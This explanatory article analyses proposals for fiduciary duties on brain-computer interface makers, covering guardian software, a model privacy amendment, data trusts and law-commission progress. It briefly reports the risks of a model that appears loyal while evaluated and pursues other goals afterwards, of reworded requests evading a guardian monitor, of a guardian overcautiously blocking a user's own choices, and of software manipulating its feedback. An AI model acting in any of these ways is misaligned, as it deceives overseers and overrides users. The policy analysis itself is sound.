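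Monitoring would continue after the device went on sale. As an implant's electrodes wear out, its model may fill in missing signals from what it has learned, so its output could stay fluent while less of it came from the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues want monitoring to detect when helpful repair becomes fabrication. They also want hardware safeguards, because a compromised component from an outside supplier could bias the output or leak data even if the software were sound.

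The paper describes a design but doesn't report a working guardian for any brain device, and speed could be an obstacle. Harrell's decoder makes a new estimate every 80 milliseconds, and a guardian that reviewed each one would have to keep up on equipment with limited computing power. Reviewing finished sentences would be easier, but controlling a robotic arm offers no equivalent pause for review.

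### Signals that come before a decision

The paper's main example is a BCI that someone paralysed in all four limbs uses to control a robotic arm. Parts of her brain start preparing to reach for an object before she is aware of deciding to do so. The software could detect both this preparatory activity and her later conscious intention. If developers trained it only for speed, it might learn to move the arm on the preparatory signal alone.

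The guardian would forbid that. It would let the preparatory signal make the arm more responsive, so that the arm performed better once she intended to reach, but it would not let the signal start the movement. The system would also check periodically whether its predictions matched what she then did. If they did not, it would recalibrate and give more weight to her conscious commands.

This is a sensible default, because people often begin preparing a movement and then change their minds, but it would not suit every use. Nancy Smith's implant detected her intention to play a note hundreds of milliseconds before she consciously tried to, and a musician might prefer an instrument that didn't wait for the conscious attempt. The paper also leaves open how the software would tell a conscious intention from a preparatory signal. Both are patterns of brain activity, and the user's account of when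 she decided comes too late for the software to use.

The rule also controls when the arm moves but not what it moves towards. Suppose a coffee company paid to make the arm slightly more responsive to its brand. The arm would still wait until the woman intended to reach for the coffee, but would then drift towards that company's jar. The rule lets the software adjust the arm's responsiveness, so protecting her would require a separate rule against such payments.

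### Benthall and Shekman's procedure

Bhattacharjee and colleagues start with the duties and look for software that can carry them out, while Benthall and Shekman start with questions a designer should answer before writing any rules. Their procedure has six steps, and an auditor can use the same questions to examine a finished system. The last column applies the questions to the robotic arm.

| Step | Question | For the robotic arm |
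|---|---|---|
| Context | What is the system for, and what rules already apply there? | Helping a paralysed woman handle objects at home |
| Identification | Whose interests must it serve? | Hers, and not those of her insurer or the arm's maker |
| Assessment | How will the designer find out what those interests are? | From her instructions, her corrections and measures of her well-being |
| Aggregation | If it serves several people, how will it balance their interests? | By weighing hers with those of other users who share the same model |
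| Loyalty | Is the system aligned with those interests? | It reaches for the coffee she wants, whoever has paid |
| Care | Is it as prudent as the setting demands? | It does not spill the coffee on her |

The second step is easy to neglect. Benthall and Shekman give the example of a medical system that serves patients, while the staff who operate it use a separate interface that simply obeys them. If an implant's designer did not make this distinction, the software might treat a clinic's instructions as the patient's.

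The 2025 paper gives less attention to aggregation, although a brain foundation model has many users by definition. An update might improve the decoder for most of them but worsen it for a few with unusual injuries. Benthall and Shekman borrow a duty of impartiality from trust law, which lets a fiduciary treat beneficiaries unequally as long as neither self-interest nor favouritism influences the decision. Under that duty, a company could release the update because it helped more people, but not because the people it helped paid more. A guardian that monitored one user at a time could not detect which reason was behind the release.

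Benthall and Shekman write that while the law remains unsettled, following their procedure will be "necessary at best, and never sufficient" for compliance. They also acknowledge that some legal scholars doubt whether anyone can engineer compliance with fiduciary duties at all.

### Measuring best interests

The assessment step is the hardest to carry out, even when everyone agrees that the user's own wishes should count. A system that learns from behaviour has to infer motives, and many motives can explain the same behaviour. A lawyer who keeps a secret may care about her client or may fear losing her licence. A guardian trained by watching her could learn either motive, and how it behaved once nobody could punish it would depend on which one it had learned. Benthall and Shekman are more hopeful about having experts deliberately teach the system its goals.

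Users' behaviour is also an imperfect guide to their interests, partly because people are impatient. Suppose a rehabilitation device has estimated that skipping a tiring exercise is worth 5 points to its user today. Doing the exercise is worth 1 point today and 6 next week. The device multiplies next week's points by a factor β, which represents patience:

value of exercising = 1 + 6β

Exercising is worth 4 points if β is 0.5 and 6.4 points if β is 0.9, and the device recommends it only in the second case. Benthall and Shekman suggest that a fiduciary system might learn what someone values and advise them as if they were more patient. That could be good advice, but the provider would choose β, and a provider that charged for each session would earn more by setting it high.

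Benthall and Shekman advise against letting a system keep revising its model of people's interests while it operates, because it could learn to manipulate the feedback. This would be especially dangerous in a stimulator that affects mood. If the software learned from its user's satisfaction, it could raise that satisfaction by changing him instead of serving him better.

The law can make measurement easier by setting a standard. The "prudent investor rule" requires trustees who invest money to follow accepted methods of managing risk, so they do not have to discover each beneficiary's deepest wishes. Benthall and Shekman imagine a similar "prudent user rule" for an addictive social network, whose owner could not cite the hours people spent on it as proof that it served them. For a brain device, such a standard could rule out obviously bad measures, though researchers would first need better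 evidence about how long-term use affects people.

A ban on conflicts of interest needs much less measurement, because nobody has to calculate the value of an exercise to know that the company should not set β according to its revenue.

### The four clauses of the model amendment

The 2025 paper includes a short model amendment to privacy law. Its terms match those of the California Consumer Privacy Act, which the paper treats as a foundation. The amendment would make any "Business" that collects or processes neural data a "Fiduciary Data Controller" with duties to the "Consumer".

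California's Act defines a business as a for-profit company that passes one of several thresholds, such as annual revenue. The university team behind Harrell's implant would fall outside that definition, and so might a start-up with a few dozen users. A firm that only supplied the language model inside an implant might also not qualify, since the Act treats many suppliers as service providers.

The amendment doesn't define neural data. California's existing definition would include Meta's wristband but exclude mental states inferred from signals such as heart rate. Farahany herself has argued for a wider category. *Beyond neural data* (Magee, Ienca and Farahany, 2024) uses the term "cognitive biometrics" in discussing consumer devices that process data about people's mental states. Two articles from October 2026 question whether neural data is the right category for such laws. *Rethinking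 Privacy of the Mind* (Solove, 2026) considers protecting neural data insufficient. The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it's used, not where it's from* (2026) favours laws based on use, partly to avoid obstructing basic research. A fiduciary duty already concerns use, but under this amendment it would apply only once the company had handled neural data.

The first clause contains the duty of loyalty. A company may not "utilize or monetize" neural data in a way that conflicts with the consumer's best interests. This would help the student who got a subscription offer through her headband when she was tired, because the company used her readings against her. The duty is less paternalistic than it might sound, since it forbids certain uses but doesn't require the company to pursue her welfare.

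But the clause covers only what a company does with neural data. If the headband's maker left out its most effective exercise to keep customers subscribing, it might not have used any brain recordings. Autonomic Technologies did not need anyone's neural data to withhold its software. The man whose implant said "Penny's" could plausibly argue that the decoder had used his brain signals to produce the sponsored word, but his provider would say that the café had paid for a change to the language model. A legislature could close this gap by extending the duty to how a company designs, runs and supports the device.

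The clause is also weaker than a trustee's duty, because it forbids only profits that conflict with the user's interests. The paper counts disclosure as part of loyalty, but the clause doesn't require a company to reveal who pays it.

The second clause sets out a duty of care that requires strong security, testing to prevent manipulation, and continuous monitoring of any AI that acts on neural data. This goes well beyond Colorado's duty of care, which concerns only unauthorised access. But a company might argue that it met the duty by running the tests, even if the manipulation continued.

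Under the third clause, a company may share neural data only with explicit, informed consent and "solely for the Consumer's benefit". The second condition would stop a company from selling recordings just because someone had clicked "agree". Read literally, it would also stop a woman with epilepsy from donating hers to research that could help only future patients. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cannot have intended this, because elsewhere they say users should be able to share brain data for health research. The clause needs an exception for donations that users make freely and that earn the company nothing.

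The fourth clause requires companies to make "substantial decisions" by their AI explainable, so that regulators, auditors and consumers can find out whether the system acted in the consumer's interests. It's unclear whether choosing one word in a conversation is a substantial decision, and a bias that someone paid for might consist entirely of decisions too small to count.

The amendment has several important gaps. It specifies no remedy, although the paper calls for meaningful ones. California's privacy agency and attorney general could presumably enforce it, but the state's Act lets individuals sue over data breaches and not over most other violations, so a user would have no clear way to claim the company's profits. The amendment also doesn't say whether informed consent can excuse a conflict of interest. On a strict reading it cannot, which would be safer for people with tightly coupled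 devices but would forbid some arrangements they might reasonably want. Finally, the amendment doesn't require a company to keep supporting an implant or to help another firm take over the support.

### A model trained on people's sleep

In February 2026, NextSense began selling earbuds that read brain activity and play sounds to deepen sleep, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Imagine another company with a similar product and 40,000 customers, who have agreed that it may use their recordings "to improve our services". It trains a model on those recordings and licenses it to a carmaker for $10 million to detect drowsy drivers. The model also makes the earbuds slightly better. Companies have good reason to consider such deals. LaCasse's *New OECD report examines neural data governance issues* quotes an October 2026 paper from the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, describing brain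 data as an increasingly valuable resource for research and product development.

Under the first clause, the company would argue that nobody's interests had suffered. The customers sleep as well as before, or better, and the roads may be safer, so a court might well agree. The third clause might not apply, because the company has shared a model and no recordings. The fourth would be irrelevant, since the model made no decision about any customer. The second would require good security and testing, which the company could provide and still keep all the money.

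The answer would change if the buyer were a life insurer that used the model to charge poor sleepers more. Some of the company's customers would then pay higher premiums because of a model built from their own sleep data. The first clause should forbid that licence, although the company would say that the insurer caused the harm. The clause would not protect poor sleepers who never owned the earbuds.

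A trustee's duty would give the customers a claim in both cases. The company earned $10 million from recordings it held because people wanted to sleep better, and they could not have learned about the carmaker from the phrase "to improve our services." Without their informed consent, the company would have to give up the profit, less any allowance for its engineers' work. The fee comes to $250 per customer before that allowance and other costs. Davis Wright Tremaine describes a proposal by the scholar Katharina Pistor that would reach a similar result by treating the people who produce data as co-owners of the combined dataset, with the company as their fiduciary agent.

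If a legislature wanted the amendment to have this effect, it could require separate permission for commercial training, with the buyer and the fee disclosed. Customers who refused should keep all of their earbuds' functions.

### A guardian the provider builds

A guardian might not have stopped the earbud company either. The provider writes the guardian's rules, hires the experts who train it and decides when to update it, so the provider could list model training among the approved uses of data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues concede that developers set the limits of any technical safeguard and can loosen them under financial pressure. OpenAI's separation of its advertising and answering systems has the same weakness.

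Bhattacharjee and colleagues also warn that a model may learn during training to appear loyal while its developers are evaluating it and pursue other goals afterwards. Even a guardian that isn't deceptive can learn only from what its trainers notice. They would punish it for sending brain recordings to an advertiser, but the same request might get through if it were described as "quality research". The paper acknowledges that unfamiliar or reworded requests could slip past a guardian, and that someone could pose as the user to obtain her data.

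Even a perfectly honest guardian would miss some disloyalty, because it judges proposed actions, and whether an action is disloyal can depend on a payment. When an implant is about to say "Penny's", the guardian can identify the name of a café, but it has no information about whether the café paid for the mention unless the provider discloses it. No single sentence would reveal the pattern. Guardians are therefore better suited to care and confidentiality, where the software can check an action against a rule. Checking for loyalty also requires someone to inspect the company's contracts and accounts. A statute should state explicitly that a guardian's approval is no defence.

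A guardian can also be too protective. Bhattacharjee and colleagues worry that it might refuse to send a user's brain data to a recipient it distrusts, even when she has decided the benefit is worth the risk. Following the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, they want it to warn her or suggest a safer option instead of blocking her. They also propose "dynamic consent", in which the system pauses if it detects confusion or pressure, explains the choice again, and goes ahead once she shows that she understands.

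Warnings are a good solution, but the system's power to pause a user's requests needs limits. If a user asked to export her recordings to a competitor, the provider would benefit from a system that readily classified her as confused. The system should not be allowed to delay her request to leave the service, stop sharing data or switch off the device based on its own reading of her brain.

### Audits, data trusts and benefit corporations

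Besides the guardian, Bhattacharjee and colleagues want standard tests of whether a system puts its user first, monitoring that both users and regulators can see, and outside review boards with expertise in neuroscience, AI and clinical care. The boards could look for patterns of subtle nudging that automated checks miss.

Outside audit is the most promising of the paper's replies, because an auditor can examine the company's payments as well as its software to check whether a sponsor has biased a decoder. Developers already use adversarial testing on chatbots, and researchers have developed methods for auditing algorithms, but the paper cites no audit of a brain device for loyalty. An audit would be less convincing if the company chose the auditor and could end the contract after a bad report.

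Their second reply is to have a data trust or cooperative, rather than the company, hold the stored brain data. It would owe its duties to the users, and the company could use the data only on terms that served the users. This would suit the earbud case well, because the trust could refuse the insurer, license the recordings for the carmaker's model and pass part of the fee on to them.

The European Union's regime for data intermediaries is the closest thing to a legal trial of this idea. An intermediary may use the data only to provide its service. Benthall and Shekman note that it also may not make its prices depend on how much a customer uses any other service. But the regime doesn't require headset makers to hand over their users' data, and the Commission has proposed making it voluntary. The 2025 paper reports no trial of a trust or cooperative for neural data. A trust also could not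 easily prevent a biased decoder, because the implant has to process signals as they arrive and the trust could only control what happened to the recordings afterwards.

The third reply is to make the company a public benefit corporation, a business whose charter commits it to some public purpose alongside profit. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think a BCI maker's charter could commit it to mental privacy and users' autonomy, which would protect directors who turned down a profitable but manipulative product.

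Businesses have used this form for years, which gives some evidence of how much it restrains them. OpenAI's commercial arm became a public benefit corporation in October 2025 and began testing advertisements in ChatGPT less than four months later. That doesn't show that OpenAI broke its charter, because directors of such a company may balance its public purpose against shareholders' returns. A fiduciary, however, may not balance its own profit against the user's interests. The form gives well-meaning directors more freedom, but it gives users no rights, because in Delaware only shareholders can sue to enforce the public purpose.

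### The Uniform Law Commission

No detailed reply to the 2025 paper seems to have appeared by late 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's survey of fiduciary ideas for neurotechnology, published that year, discusses Balkin as well as Benthall and Shekman, but doesn't mention the paper. The survey records two general objections, that the industry should regulate itself and that fiduciary duties are too vague to apply. The model amendment is open to the second objection because it leaves "best interests" undefined.

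The most likely route from the paper to legislation is the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts laws for American states to adopt. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that its work on mental privacy could lead to common fiduciary protections. The commission's *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees* (2024) announced a study committee on mental privacy, cognitive biometrics and neural data, which will assess whether a uniform or model act is needed and feasible. Farahany chairs it, according to The Record's *What brain privacy will look like in the age of neurotech*, so the committee should at least consider fiduciary duties. Its published instructions mention the misuse of neural data but not loyalty.

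The work has moved slowly. The commission announced a study of trade secrets law at the same time as the one on neural data. The Uniform Law Commission's *ULC 2025 Annual Meeting Highlights* (2025) reported that the trade secrets project had moved on to drafting but the neural data project had not. In spring 2026 the commission's *Study Committees* still listed neural data as under study. None of the four acts that the commission approved that July dealt with neural data, according to Stradley Ronon's *Uniform Law Commission Approves Four New Acts at Annual Meeting* (2026).

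If the study committee recommends an act, the commission's executive committee must first agree to draft one. The Virginia commissioners' *Report of the Commissioners for the Promotion of Uniformity of Legislation* (2026) explains that the commission's bylaws then require at least two years of drafting and two readings at annual meetings. A finished act is therefore unlikely before the end of 2028, and it would have no force until a state adopted it. Adoption is far from automatic. In Virginia's 2025 session, legislation based on a uniform act on moving easements was vetoed, and legislation based on another on health care decisions failed.
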